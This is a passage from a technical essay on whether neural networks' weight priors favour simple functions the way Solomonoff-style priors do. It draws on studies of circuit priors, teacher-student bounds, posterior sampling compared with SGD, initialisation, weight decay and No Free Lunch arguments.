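For networks that don't loop, circuits may be a better comparison than programs. In a comment on the discussion, *some afaik-open problems relating to bridging parametrized bayes with sth like solomonoff*, Hänni therefore proposes comparing networks with a prior that favours small Boolean circuits. This requires two steps that, as far as Hänni knows, nobody has worked out.

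One task is to show that a uniform prior over all circuits up to a given size behaves like a prior that favours small circuits. The free-bits argument doesn't settle this, because a circuit has no end point after which the machine ignores the rest. Hänni suspects the claim could fail unless one carefully chooses the types of circuit and how to describe them. It might also hold only up to a certain maximum size.

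A simple example supports this suspicion. Suppose a circuit has ten input variables and 1,000 gates. Each gate reads two wires chosen at random from the variables and the earlier gates, and the last gate gives the output. The chance that the last gate reads two variables directly, leaving the other gates unused, is about 1 in 10,000. With a million gates, it falls to about 1 in 10 billion. Large circuits may compute the same simple functions in other ways, but this way becomes rarer as the number of gates grows. Now suppose each wire has an even chance of coming from a variable. The last gate then reads two variables with a probability of at least 1/4, however many gates there are. So a small change in how we draw random circuits determines whether adding gates makes this way of computing a simple function rarer.

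The other missing step is from a real network, with its particular prior over weights, to a uniform prior over circuits. Hänni stresses that many combinations of architecture and prior probably generalise badly, so the argument shouldn't cover all of them. The suggested counterexample is an infinitely wide, fully connected network that learns Boolean functions with inputs of −1 and 1. Hänni believes this network in effect fits a weighted sum of parities, which is more like fitting a polynomial than searching for a small circuit. This may be because it can't learn the intermediate variables that deep circuits depend on.

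Hänni warns that the calculation behind this example is rough, but a counting argument supports the same conclusion. After m examples, the average prediction of such a learner is a weighted sum of m functions, one for each input it has seen. With 20 input bits, there are 184,756 parities of exactly ten bits, and the prior treats them all alike. The learner can therefore capture, on average, at most m/184,756 of the variation in such a parity, or about 5% after 10,000 examples. Nine XOR gates can compute such a parity, so a learner with a prior over small circuits should need at most a few hundred examples. A network of ordinary width can have exactly the same Gaussian over its weights, so any argument for the Gaussian must also depend on the width.

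*Solomonoff induction* (2026) expresses doubt that universal induction will explain why networks favour simple functions, and recommends studying the assumptions in the network's own prior instead. Researchers have done this with some precision for networks much simpler than a transformer.

### Wide networks and narrow teachers

Buzaglo and colleagues prove that free weights do help in networks that don't loop. They suppose that a narrow network, the teacher, produces the labels. The learner is a wider network of the same depth, whose weights someone redraws at random until it fits every training label. This gives a single draw from the posterior. If a random draw computes exactly the teacher's function with probability p, then

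N ≥ (ln(1/p) + 3 ln(2/δ)) / ε

examples are enough to keep the learner's error rate below ε with probability at least 1 − δ. After roughly 1/p draws, the teacher's own function has probably turned up. The learner is therefore in effect choosing from a list of about 1/p functions that doesn't depend on the data, and a bad function is unlikely to fit many examples by luck. The PAC-Bayes theorem described earlier gives a similar limit for the average draw, whereas this one covers nearly every draw.

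We still need to show that p isn't too small. Suppose that each weight takes one of 256 values, including zero, with equal probability, and that the networks have one hidden layer and no biases. The learner computes the teacher's function if some of its hidden units copy the teacher's and all its other hidden units have an outgoing weight of zero. The incoming weights of those other units can then take any value.

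With 100 inputs, ten hidden units in the teacher and 1,000 in the learner, this fixes 1,000 incoming and 1,000 outgoing weights. At 8 bits each, that is 16,000 of the 808,000 bits in the learner's weights. About 222,000 examples are then enough for an error rate of 5% with 99% confidence. A standard bound based on the number of possible settings of the learner's weights would require 11 million.

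In deeper networks, spare units require more numbers to take particular values. The table shows roughly how many must do so in a layer between two hidden layers, if the teacher has 100 units in each hidden layer and the learner has 1,000.

| What must be fixed | Numbers to fix |
|---|---|
| The teacher's own weights | 10,000 |
| The learner's weights, if each unit has an adjustable scale | 12,000 |
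| The learner's weights, in a plain network | 100,000 |
| All the learner's weights | 1,000,000 |

In the plain network, each copy of a teacher unit needs a zero weight from each of the 900 spare units in the layer below. If the network multiplies each unit's input by an adjustable scale, setting that scale and the bias to zero silences a spare unit. Many practical designs include such scales, so this detail of the architecture can greatly affect how freely the unused weights can vary. Even with scales, each spare unit takes a fixed number of bits, as in Bushnaq's constructions.

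Buzaglo and colleagues also treat a two-layer network in which the direction of each weight vector is uniformly random, as it is under a Gaussian. The learner can't copy the teacher's weights exactly, so the training examples must lie some distance from the points where a teacher unit or the output changes sign. If each example's angle to every teacher unit's boundary is at least 0.01 radians, each incoming weight in the teacher adds about 6.6 bits to the bound. Each of the learner's hidden units again adds something too. For normally distributed inputs, the researchers found margins close to the limit of numerical precision, so this bound is no better than the one for weights with a fixed set of values.

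The theorem's practical usefulness depends on whether a narrow teacher exists. ResNet50, an image network, has an error rate of about 25% on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The theorem would account for this error rate if a network 5% as wide in every layer, with about 159,000 weights, could label the images correctly. Nobody knows whether such a network exists. Buzaglo and colleagues expect similar results for attention layers with spare heads, but only without layer normalisation, which transformers normally have. The restriction makes sense because normalisation divides each vector by the spread of all its entries, so entries the teacher doesn't use would affect those it does.

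The width of a network also differs from the length of the shortest program that generates its weights. If a teacher's weights are the binary digits of π, a short program can generate all of them, but the theorem gives the same bound for this teacher as for one of equal size with arbitrary weights. The bound therefore shows that the prior adapts to the number of units a function needs, but not whether it also favours regular patterns among the weights.

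### Networks that spell out logical formulas

*Characterising the Inductive Biases of Neural Networks on Boolean Data* (Mingard, Seier and colleagues, 2025) studies a network whose function can be read as a logical formula. Mingard's doctoral thesis, *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks* (2025), gives a fuller account. The network has one hidden layer, whose incoming weights are each −1, 0 or 1. Each hidden unit checks a clause such as "x₁ is 1 and x₃ is 0". A weight of 1 requires the variable to be 1, −1 requires it to be 0, and 0 leaves it out of the clause. The output is 1 if at least one clause is true, though a random sign can reverse all the outputs.

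Formulas of this kind are in disjunctive normal form (DNF) and can express any Boolean function. Mingard measures a function's complexity by the smallest number of variables, counting repetitions, in any DNF formula for it. This equals the smallest possible number of non-zero incoming weights, and therefore also the smallest possible sum of their squares. The correspondence between small weights and short formulas is exact here, without the large-K limit that Musat's theorem requires.

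Mingard estimated the prior for networks with four inputs by drawing the incoming weights uniformly from the three values 100 million times. The draws produced all but 631 of the 65,536 possible functions. Constant functions were by far the most common, and functions with short formulas generally had exponentially higher probability than those with long ones. Parities were an exception, much rarer than other functions of the same complexity.

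The prior's preference for constants grows stronger with more inputs. In the experiments with seven inputs, the networks had 128 hidden units. A random clause is true for a given input string with probability about (2/3)^7, or 6%, because the clause must either ignore or match each variable. So on average, more than seven of the 128 clauses are true for a given string, and the chance that none is true is only about 0.05%. The network therefore has at least a 94% chance of giving all 128 strings the same output.

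The function that copies one input bit has the shortest formula of any non-constant function, a single variable, but its prior probability is tiny. To copy x₁, practically every clause must require x₁ to be 1, because a clause without that requirement would be true for some string in which x₁ is 0. Each clause includes the requirement with a probability of about 1/3, so all 128 include it with a probability of about 2⁻²⁰³. A function that is 1 for only one string is much more likely, with a prior probability of about 2⁻¹², although its shortest formula mentions all seven variables.

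A table of all the labels would take only 128 bits. A Bayesian learner with this prior would therefore have a higher total log loss than coin flipping if it predicted all 128 labels of the copying function in turn, although most of that loss would come early. The prior broadly favours short formulas over long ones, but a function can have the shortest possible formula and still be very improbable.

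The spare units are again the cause. In Mingard's prior, every hidden unit with a non-zero incoming weight affects the output, so no unit can simply be off. If each unit's outgoing weight had an even chance of being zero, the number of bits needed to copy a bit would drop to roughly 80.

A penalty on non-zero weights helped much more. Mingard trained the seven-input networks with a sampling method that accepts or rejects random changes to the weights. With the penalty, the network learned from 64 labels to copy a bit perfectly, and on the parity of four bits it found the shortest formula, which has eight clauses. Without the penalty, accuracy on parities of six or seven bits never rose above chance. On the parity of all seven bits, whose shortest formula has 64 clauses, more data made the predictions worse. So here a preference for small weights had much of the effect that the uniform prior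 should have on its own under the free-bits argument.

### Random looped transformers

Looped networks have the strongest claim to resemble programs, since they can run any program. Musat (2026) asks in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* whether the link between small weights and short programs extends to the whole prior over these networks' weights. The weights are again multiples of a fixed smallest size δ. Musat draws each weight independently from the same distribution, which can change with the network's size, and lets the network grow without limit. The result depends on the expected number of non-zero weights.

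If that number stays finite, almost no network produces any output. To do so, a network needs at least one internal coordinate with a non-zero weight leading into it and another leading from it to the output. A few non-zero weights in a vast network almost never form such a connection. Musat proves that a network with d weights, of which μ are non-zero on average, has a probability of at most about 2μ²/d of producing any output or halting. With a billion weights and an average of 1,000 non-zero ones, at most about 0.2% of networks produce any output or halt.

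If the expected number of non-zero weights grows without limit, the networks can be active. But the actual number stays close to its average, so the probability that the norm is below any fixed limit shrinks to zero. An independent prior therefore can't give a fixed share of its probability to working networks of small norm as the network grows.

Musat also considers defining a prior directly from the smallest norm. Let M(f) be the smallest sum of squared weights that computes f, in units of δ², and let the probability of f be proportional to β^(−M(f)) for some β. These probabilities can't add up to one for any β, unless something else limits the size of the programs. The number of functions of complexity K grows roughly like 2^K, but M(f) grows like K/log₂ K, more slowly than program length. With β = 2^20, β^(−M(f)) is about 2^(−1,003,000) at a complexity of a million bits, just small enough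 to offset the number of functions. At two million bits it is about 2^(−1,911,000), so its sum over those functions is about 2^89,000. A larger β only moves the problem to a higher complexity.

A Gaussian over the weights of a finite network does integrate to one, and it also doesn't have this form. The probability it gives to a function comes from all the weight settings that compute that function, and most of those may have norms far above the smallest.

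For the same reason, Musat's result about large norms may be weaker evidence against the Gaussian than it looks. A network with large weights can compute a function that small weights could also compute. Padded programs show that large norms can be harmless. In a random code of a million bits, about half the bits are ones, and codes with only a few ones almost never occur. The functions these codes compute still follow the universal prior, because most of the ones have no effect on the output.

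Musat leaves open whether random weights could produce a sensible prior over programs when the expected norm is infinite. This case includes the distributions normally used to initialize weights, since almost none of their weights are exactly zero and the expected norm grows with the network. Musat also leaves open what happens if network size is itself random, so that small networks keep some probability.

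## Does a trained network's success come from the prior, the training method or the data?

The guarantees for Bayesian learning apply to a learner that averages over all weight settings or draws one at random from the posterior. Developers instead use gradient descent, usually stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which starts from a single random draw of the weights and repeatedly adjusts them to lower the loss on a small random batch of examples. If SGD finds good functions that are rare in the posterior, the Gaussian prior needs less justification, because it doesn't have to favour those functions strongly. But SGD would then need its own justification, since the No Free Lunch theorems apply to every learner.

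One can separate the prior's influence from the training method's by training a network without gradients. The procedure in Buzaglo and colleagues' theorem does this by redrawing all the weights from the prior until the network fits every training label. If the resulting posterior draws are as accurate on new data as networks trained with SGD, the training method can't be adding much.

The obstacle is the number of draws needed, which on average is one divided by the prior probability that a random network fits all the labels. If random networks matched the labels only as often as coin flips would, fitting 32 examples would take about four billion draws, and fitting 100 would take about 10^30.

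### SGD as a posterior sampler

There is a theoretical reason to expect SGD to resemble Bayesian learning somewhat. If we add random noise of the right strength to each small gradient step, the weights eventually visit each region of weight space in proportion to its posterior probability. SGD is already noisy, because every batch gives a slightly different gradient. *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2017) describes how SGD with a constant step size moves towards a minimum of the loss and then bounces around it, which approximates a posterior under the right settings. According to *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017), SGD would match the posterior only if its noise were the same everywhere and equally strong in all directions. The noise from real batches is usually much stronger in some directions than in others.

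In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) compared trained networks with samples from the Bayesian posterior. They trained a fully connected network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units to tell even handwritten digits from odd ones, using 10,000 images. They did this a million times from different random weights, and each time recorded how the network labelled the same 100 new images. They treated each of the 2^100 possible labellings as a function. They also drew a million labellings from the posterior, using the Gaussian process that such a network approaches as its width grows.

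The average error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the posterior. Both methods found 913 of the same labellings, which accounted for 97.7% of the SGD runs and 99.96% of the posterior draws. The two methods' probabilities for a common labelling typically differed by less than a factor of ten. The researchers saw strong correlations for other optimisers, convolutional networks and an LSTM that classified film reviews. They concluded that the posterior mainly determines what SGD finds and the choice of optimiser makes smaller, "second order" differences.

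The two methods agree partly because both are accurate. Each averages fewer than two errors per 100 images, so it must put most of its probability on the tiny share of labellings with few errors. Mingard and colleagues also found that they could estimate the probability of several errors occurring together by multiplying the probabilities of the individual errors. The match therefore seems to consist largely of both methods tending to misclassify the same images. They also used the posterior of an infinitely wide network, which may differ from the posterior of the network they trained.

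### Guess and check

*Loss Landscapes are All You Need* (Chiang, Ni and colleagues, 2023) avoided the infinite-width approximation by drawing real networks at random until one fit the training data, a procedure called "guess and check". The experiments used LeNet, a small convolutional network with more than 10,000 weights, and between 2 and 32 training images from two classes. Some settings of LeNet's weights label all the training images correctly but get all 10,000 test images wrong. Even so, the networks found by guess and check were about as accurate as those trained with SGD.

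To explain this, Chiang and colleagues proposed the volume hypothesis that weights that generalise well make up most of the volume of weights that fit the training data. With a non-uniform prior such as a Gaussian, "volume" means prior probability.

Chiang and colleagues compared networks only with others that had a similar training loss, after adjusting for the size of the weights. They acknowledge in their slides, *Loss landscape is all you need*, that SGD would do much better without this restriction, because most networks found by guessing have a higher loss.

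Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, traced the apparent tie to the starting weights. Chiang and colleagues had drawn every weight uniformly between −1 and 1. Weights this large produce extreme outputs, so during SGD the loss is close to zero as soon as the labels are right, and training practically stops with the boundary between the classes still close to some of the training images. The range doesn't affect guess and check, because the scale of the weights doesn't change this ReLU network's labels.

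Peleg and Hein trained 2,000 networks on 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. Starting from weights between −1 and 1, SGD reached an average test accuracy of 83.6%, compared with 82.8% for guess and check. With Kaiming initialisation, a standard scheme that scales the weights to each layer's width, SGD reached 96.3%, while the accuracy of guess and check didn't change. When they started SGD from networks that guess and check had found, it improved almost all of them. The best networks therefore fill only a small part of the volume of weights that fit the 16 images.

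Much of the trained network's success came from the prior, which raised accuracy on new images from 50%, the level under a uniform prior over functions, to about 83%. Gradient training raised it further, to about 96%.

Peleg and Hein also varied the size of the network, using up to 32 training images. Widening it improved SGD but made little difference to guess and check. The probability that a random network fit the labels stayed the same despite the extra weights. Adding layers made random networks less likely to fit the labels and less accurate when they did. SGD also got worse or stayed level, which suggests that the harm came from the architecture's prior. Peleg and Hein expect deeper networks to do better with more data, but guess and check can't test this.

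### Typical weights with more data

*Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network* (2022) used a method from physics to measure volumes of weight space too small to find by guessing. The entropy in the title is the logarithm of such a volume. For a small network that had to separate points on a spiral, most of the volume with zero training error also had very high test accuracy.

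*High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025; journal version 2026) extended this to four tasks. It treated the weights as particles in a physical simulation and estimated the volume of weight space for each combination of training loss and test performance. At low training loss, the typical network usually did at least as well as networks trained with SGD. The advantage faded in a network of width 1,000. The prior was uniform over a box of weights.

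*Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?* applies the same approach to grokking, in which a network fits its training data long before it generalises. The researchers found that typical weights had a larger advantage in this setting. They suggest that gradient methods lower the loss too quickly and get trapped in weights that don't generalise, much as a liquid that cools too fast becomes glass instead of a crystal. Their optimiser, based on the physical simulation, avoided the delay and found good solutions with large weight norms. So gradient descent does worse than the prior would on at least some tasks.

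### Counting networks with the Wang–Landau method

Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko noticed in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026) that the conflicting studies had used very different amounts of data. Peleg and Hein used at most 32 training examples, while Yang and colleagues used far more. Pakman and colleagues therefore tested training sets of 30, 300 and 600 images, with ten classes instead of two.

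In the simplified networks, each weight is either +1 or −1 and every combination is equally likely, so the volume of a set of weights is the number of settings in it. Let g(A, Q) be the number of weight settings that label A training images and Q test images correctly. Comparing g across values of Q, with A set to the total number of training images, shows how well a typical network that fits the training data does on the test images.

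Nobody can check all 2^76,000 settings, so the researchers used the Wang–Landau algorithm, which estimates g by a random walk. Suppose 1,000 settings have 60% accuracy and only one has 90%. A walker that always accepts a move from 60% to 90%, but accepts the reverse move only one time in 1,000, will spend equal time at both. The acceptance rates that even out the visits therefore reveal the ratio of the counts. Since the true counts are unknown, the algorithm adjusts its estimates as it goes:

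1. Set every g(A, Q) to 1 and choose a multiplier f, at first about 2.718.
2. Flip a few randomly chosen weights, typically between three and nine, and measure the new network's accuracies A′ and Q′.
3. Accept the change with probability g(A, Q)/g(A′, Q′), or always if this ratio is above 1.
4. Multiply the estimate of g at the walker's current accuracies by f, which discourages it from returning, and record the visit.
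5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the visits are nearly even, for instance when the least visited combination has at least 80% of the average number. Then clear the record of visits, replace f by its square root and continue.

The researchers stopped after f had fallen to about 1.000008, when another visit hardly changes the estimate. To save time, they considered only networks with at most five training errors and test accuracy within a ten-point range around the peak. They divided this range into overlapping regions among four or six walkers, and the walkers sometimes exchanged networks. The longest run took 645 hours and nearly a billion steps per walker.

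The base network had one convolutional layer and two fully connected layers, with 75,958 weights. A deeper version had a second convolutional layer and 76,282 weights, and a wider one had twice as many hidden units and 151,862 weights. Each cell in the table gives the test accuracy in percent for random sampling, then for gradient descent on the whole training set, then for SGD.

| Images and network | 30 examples | 300 examples | 600 examples |
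|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, base | 28.5 / 58.7 / 55.9 | 66.6 / 83.2 / 78.3 | 75.0 / 88.5 / 81.7 |
| MNIST, deeper | 29.5 / 55.2 / 46.2 | 70.5 / 78.8 / 77.0 | 72.9 / 85.5 / 80.0 |
| MNIST, wider | 30.9 / 59.5 / 58.0 | 68.7 / 84.1 / 83.6 | 77.1 / 89.0 / 87.3 |
| Fashion-MNIST, base | 31.7 / 58.8 / 56.3 | 62.1 / 76.5 / 69.4 | 67.3 / 76.4 / 75.7 |
| Fashion-MNIST, deeper | 32.4 / 53.6 / 49.9 | 61.5 / 72.8 / 67.6 | 65.6 / 71.0 / 72.4 |
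| Fashion-MNIST, wider | 33.4 / 61.2 / 59.0 | 62.0 / 77.5 / 76.9 | 68.1 / 79.6 / 79.8 |

Averaged over the six rows, whole-set gradient descent beat random sampling by 26.8 points with 30 examples, 13.6 with 300 and 10.7 with 600. Pakman and colleagues conclude that the training method matters most when data are scarce, and that the prior increasingly determines the result as the amount of data grows. This would reconcile Peleg and Hein's findings with those of Yang and colleagues.

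The trend is less clear than it looks from the averages. Between 300 and 600 examples, the gap widened in four of the twelve comparisons, and gradient training was still ahead in all twelve at 600. A gap in percentage points also tends to shrink as both methods approach 100% accuracy. With the base network on MNIST, random sampling made 1.7 times as many errors as whole-set gradient descent when both had 30 examples, and 2.2 times as many when both had 600. On Fashion-MNIST, the ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.4. So the results don't show that the two methods would become equally good with more examples.

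On MNIST, the accuracy of random sampling in the base network rose from about 29% to 75% with more training data, without gradients. Under a uniform prior over functions it would have stayed at 10%, so the extra data helped only because the prior connects the labels of different images.

Pakman and colleagues regard the volume hypothesis as a consequence of simplicity bias, not an explanation in itself. How well a setting of the weights generalises depends on the target function, so good settings can fill most of the volume for one task and almost none for another.

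Neither Pakman nor Peleg and Hein tested a transformer. Yang and colleagues included one, but they kept its main part fixed and sampled only the small set of weights on top. Nobody has compared random sampling with gradient training for all the weights of a transformer.

### How long a network remembers its starting weights

The Gaussian also sets where training begins, and its influence could fade as training goes on. Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, measured this with ResNets, image networks with residual connections, on the CIFAR10 photographs. They varied the scale of the starting weights from 0.1 to 2.5 and recorded how much the final test accuracy depended on it. These are some results for a nine-layer network with batches of 128 images:

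| Training method | Difference between best and worst scale |
|---|---|
| SGD, learning rate 0.001 | 26.5 points |
| SGD, learning rate 0.01 | 23.8 points |
| SGD, learning rate 0.1 | 8.1 points |
| SGD, learning rate 0.01, with a strong penalty on squared weights | 0.3 points |
| Adam, learning rate 0.001 | 4.3 points |
| AdamW, learning rate 0.001 | 4.7 points |

With slow SGD, test accuracy fell from 85.0% at the smallest scale to 58.6% at the largest, although every network fit at least 99.5% of its training data. Extending training from 300 to 5,000 passes through the data hardly changed this drop. With a standard, well-tuned recipe of SGD, momentum, weight decay and altered copies of the images, accuracy no longer depended on scale and reached 94.2%.

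A network's final weights can depend on its initial weights, even in a model with just two weights, a and b. Suppose the model multiplies its input by ab, and the correct product is 1. With very small gradient steps, a² and b² change by the same amount, so a² − b² stays constant. Starting from a = b = 0.5, training ends at a = b = 1. Starting from a = 2 and b = 0, it ends near a = 2.06 and b = 0.49, which computes the same function with more than twice the sum of squares. Weight decay shrinks a² − b² exponentially, at a rate set by the decay strength times the learning rate.

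Das and colleagues therefore measure forgetting by adding up the learning rates over all steps and multiplying the sum by the decay strength. In their experiments, a total of 0.94 left a difference of 17.4 points, while a total of 4.7 left less than 1 point. Suppose a language model trains for 500,000 steps with an average learning rate of 0.0002 and a decay of 0.1. The total is 10, which would shrink a weight that received no gradient to about 1/22,000 of its starting value. The initial values drawn from the Gaussian would then be almost gone, except in parts of the network that developers exempt from decay.

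Das and colleagues conclude that the Occam's razor that matters in practice comes from regularisation that builds up during training, not from the parameter-function map at initialisation. Their experiments support only part of this. The networks use batch normalisation, which rescales the signals in each layer to a standard size, so multiplying the starting weights by 25 should leave an untrained network's labels nearly unchanged. The function prior is then almost the same at every scale, and a learner that sampled networks that fit the data from the posterior would show almost no difference between scales. Slow SGD shows a 26.5-point difference, so it departs from Bayesian learning here. A likely reason is that normalisation makes the gradients 25 times smaller when the weights are 25 times larger, so each step changes the weights 625 times less in proportion to their size.

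The prior can have a large influence even if the starting point doesn't. A good posterior sampler's results don't depend on where it started, but the prior still determines how often it visits each region. The experiments show that the scale of the starting weights matters little under modern training, but not what would happen if the architecture made different functions more likely.

### Decoupled weight decay

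Weight decay could continue to act as a Gaussian prior after the initial weights no longer influence the network. As explained earlier, weight decay corresponds exactly to a Gaussian prior under plain SGD but not under AdamW, which rescales the gradient of the loss but not the decay.

AdamW has no clear objective function, according to *Adam-family Methods with Decoupled Weight Decay in Deep Learning* (2023). *Cautious Weight Decay* (2025) suggests that AdamW minimises the loss subject to a limit of 1/λ on the size of each weight, where λ is the decay strength, but doesn't establish that AdamW converges to this solution. With λ = 0.1, the limit is 10, which in Bayesian terms would be a uniform prior between −10 and 10. This range hardly constrains weights that start with a standard deviation of 0.02.

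A Gaussian can reappear as an approximation. Adam divides each gradient by a number that includes a small constant ε. *Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers* (2024) shows that if the weights settle far inside the limit, the gradient there is about −ελw. The same condition holds at a minimum of the loss plus (ελ/2)‖w‖². With ε = 0.00000001, λ = 0.1 and OLMo 2's four trillion tokens, the matching Gaussian has a standard deviation of about 0.016, which happens to be close to that of the model's starting weights.

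But this calculation assumes noiseless gradients. With small batches, Adam's estimate of a gradient's typical size mostly reflects noise and can be much larger than ε. If that estimate were 0.00001 for some weight, the standard deviation would fall to about 0.0005. The weights may not even converge. *On the Convergence of Continuous-Time AdamW* (2026) gives conditions under which they do, and an example in which they stay bounded without converging.

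The textbook link between weight decay and a Gaussian prior therefore can't justify the way developers train language models. A model trained with AdamW may still behave much like a posterior sample, but only experiments can show whether it does.

### How far data can pay for a poor prior

Judging by the earlier calculation for OLMo 2, the quality of the prior might not matter if the dataset is large enough. For a model with 100 billion weights, again at 16 bits each, the mixture bound limits the total excess loss to 1.6 trillion bits, or 0.16 bits per token over 10 trillion training tokens.

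| Training tokens | Largest average excess loss, in bits per token |
|---|---|
| 10 trillion | 0.16 |
| 1 trillion | 1.6 |
| 100 billion | 16 |
| 1 billion | 1,600 |

Guessing at random among 50,000 tokens has a loss of 15.6 bits per token. So the bound is strong for the largest training runs, but with 100 billion tokens or fewer it doesn't guarantee that the learner will beat random guessing.

The calculation assumes that storing each weight to 16 bits barely changes the predictions, and that the prior gives the stored values a probability of at least 2^(−16) per weight. Most importantly, it assumes exact Bayesian averaging over all possible weight settings. Gradient descent doesn't do this, and it can fail to find a good setting, as it did in Shaw and colleagues' PARITY experiment.

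We can measure a related quantity in real training. If a model sees each token only once, its loss on each batch before the update measures how well it predicts data it hasn't trained on. Adding up how far these losses exceed the final loss gives the total excess loss during training. For example, if the average excess were 0.1 bits per token over 10 trillion tokens, the total would be a trillion bits, or 10 bits per weight for a model with 100 billion weights. This total reflects the prior and the training method together, so we can't use it to determine how much each contributed.

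Even when the average excess is small, the bound allows very slow learning. If the best setting loses 4 bits per token, an allowance of 1.6 trillion bits would let the learner do no better than random guessing on almost 140 billion tokens. Most specialised subjects have far less text than that.

Learning from little data therefore needs another explanation. At 16 bits per weight, the bound for LeNet's roughly 10,000 weights would be 160,000 bits, while the 16 labels in Peleg and Hein's experiment contain at most 16 bits. Yet random networks that fit those labels classified about 83% of new images correctly. Peleg and Hein found 2,000 of these networks by guessing, which would have been impossible if the negative log probability of fitting the labels under the prior were more than a few dozen bits. Useful functions must have far more probability under this prior than the number of weights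 would suggest.

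## Why would the world suit such a prior?

Which functions a prior should favour depends on the world, so facts about networks alone can't explain the prior's success, as the No Free Lunch theorems show.

### Counting functions

*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) proves a version of the theorem by counting. A learner sees the correct values for m of n inputs to a function that gives each input one of k values. The other n − m inputs could each have any of the k values, so k^(n − m) functions fit what the learner has seen. Fixing the value at one unseen input leaves k^(n − m − 1) of these functions, whichever value we fix. So however the learner uses the data, its prediction for that input is right for exactly one in k of the functions that fit.

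In their example, the inputs and the values are both the numbers from 0 to 18. The learner knows that f(4) = 4, f(8) = 8 and f(11) = 11, and has to guess f(0). About 288 quintillion functions fit, with about 15 quintillion for each of the 19 possible answers. Most people would guess that f(x) = x, which gives f(0) = 0. But the cubic

f(x) = x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11),

where we keep only the remainder after dividing by 19, fits just as well and gives f(0) = 9.

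According to classical learning theory, it is better to choose from a small set of functions, because a small set is unlikely to contain a bad function that fits many examples by luck. The function f(x) = x belongs to the set of straight lines a₁x + a₀, which has only 361 members. The cubic belongs to an equally small set, the functions x³ − 4x² + a₁x + a₀. The counting argument applies equally to both sets, even though the second looks contrived. The lines work well and the cubics badly if the true function is f(x) = x, and the reverse is true if it is the cubic. A low polynomial degree is not always a sign of a good guess either. Rounding a number down to a multiple of ten is easy to describe, but low-degree polynomials fit it very badly.

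### Why past success is not enough

Learning from experience which biases work also requires a bias. Ebtekar and colleagues argue this by applying the same count to whole problems, treating each problem as an input and the function that solves it as the value. With 19 points and 19 values, about 2 × 10^24 functions could be the solution to any one problem. Even if the first thousand problems all had simple solutions, each of those functions would be the solution to the next problem in equally many of the possible continuations. David Hume raised the same difficulty in the eighteenth century, when he pointed out that we can't justify learning from experience by its past success without assuming that experience is a guide to the future.

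Evolution produced good learners from matter that held no knowledge of the world, but selection also needs a suitable prior. Ebtekar and colleagues test this in a toy model with an infinite population of creatures, each computing one function on the 19 points. Each day the creatures receive one input, and only those whose output equals that input survive. After the inputs 4, 8 and 11, all the survivors have the right values at those three points. If the original population contained every function in equal numbers, only one survivor in 19 gets a new input right on the fourth day, which is no better than chance. Selection in this model is the same calculation as Bayes' rule, with the original population as the prior. Real evolution didn't start from a uniform population, because molecules form simple machines more readily than complicated ones.

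### Compressible data

In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) accept the theorem but think it has little to do with real problems. Almost all possible datasets are incompressible, so an average over all of them is an average over noise. They prove a version of No Free Lunch that makes this connection to compression explicit. Any classifier that predicts labels better than chance can be used to compress them, because one can send the classifier's program followed by a short code for each label it predicts well. Random labels can almost never be compressed, so the program has to be about as long as the number of bits it saves. For a million random yes-or-no labels, a classifier with a 10,000-bit program can beat coin flipping by only about 10,000 bits in total, or 0.01 bits per label.

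Real data are different. Goldblum and colleagues compressed a collection of Amazon reviews to 393 megabytes with bzip2, a standard compression program. After they shuffled the data, it compressed to only 837 megabytes. For recorded speech, the figures were 8.4 and 9.7 gigabytes.

They also tested whether different kinds of data share the same regularities. They converted tables of data on subjects such as airline delays and advertisement clicks into images, with one pixel per number, and trained small convolutional networks on them. Neighbouring pixels in these images have no special relationship, unlike those in the photographs for which such networks were designed. The networks still predicted well, and a guaranteed upper limit on their error rate, calculated from how far they could be compressed, was close to the actual rate. A preference for compressible functions thus seems to help even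 on data very different from what the networks were designed for. It isn't the best bias for tables, though, since Teney and colleagues found that decision trees usually do better on them.

The evidence on language models is weaker. The probability GPT-3 gave to a number sequence fell exponentially with the length of the formula needed to produce it, but OpenAI had trained GPT-3 on a huge amount of text, so we can learn little about its prior from this result. Goldblum and colleagues therefore also generated 100-token sequences from untrained GPT-2 models, allowing only two distinct tokens. They measured each sequence's complexity by the length of the shortest block that reproduces it when repeated.

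| Source of the sequences | Average complexity |
|---|---|
| Coin flips | 98.4 |
| Untrained GPT-2, three sizes | 98.0 |
| Trained GPT-2, three sizes | 46.3 to 60.8 |

The difference between untrained models and coin flips is tiny, but 100,000 sequences from each source are enough to be sure it is real. A mild preference for one of the two tokens would be enough to produce it, and Li and colleagues found such preferences in untrained transformers. Nearly all the bias in the trained models came from training. Like other samples from the prior, these untrained models don't show how much of its probability lies near good models of English.

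Ebtekar and colleagues have a more basic objection. They agree that real data have low complexity, but ask which language we should use to measure that complexity, and why we should expect the next dataset to be simple too. If the answer is that past datasets were simple, we still have to justify learning from past problems. Goldblum and colleagues concede that nobody can prove facts about real-world datasets mathematically.

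Kolmogorov complexity also ignores how long a program takes to find or run. A cipher can turn a 128-bit key into a million bits that look random. The key and the cipher's program are a short description of those bits, so Solomonoff's learner would soon predict them almost perfectly, but no practical learner can if the cipher is secure. The world must therefore have regularities that ordinary methods can find, not just be compressible in principle. The results with bzip2 and small networks are better evidence that it does than any argument about shortest programs.

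### Local and layered parts

*Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?* (Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick, 2016) looks for the answer in physics. If an image has a million grey pixels, each with 256 possible shades, there are 256^1,000,000 possible images. An arbitrary function that gives the probability that each image shows a cat would need a separate number for every possible image. Networks with only a few million weights estimate this probability well, so the functions people care about must be a very special subset of all possible functions.

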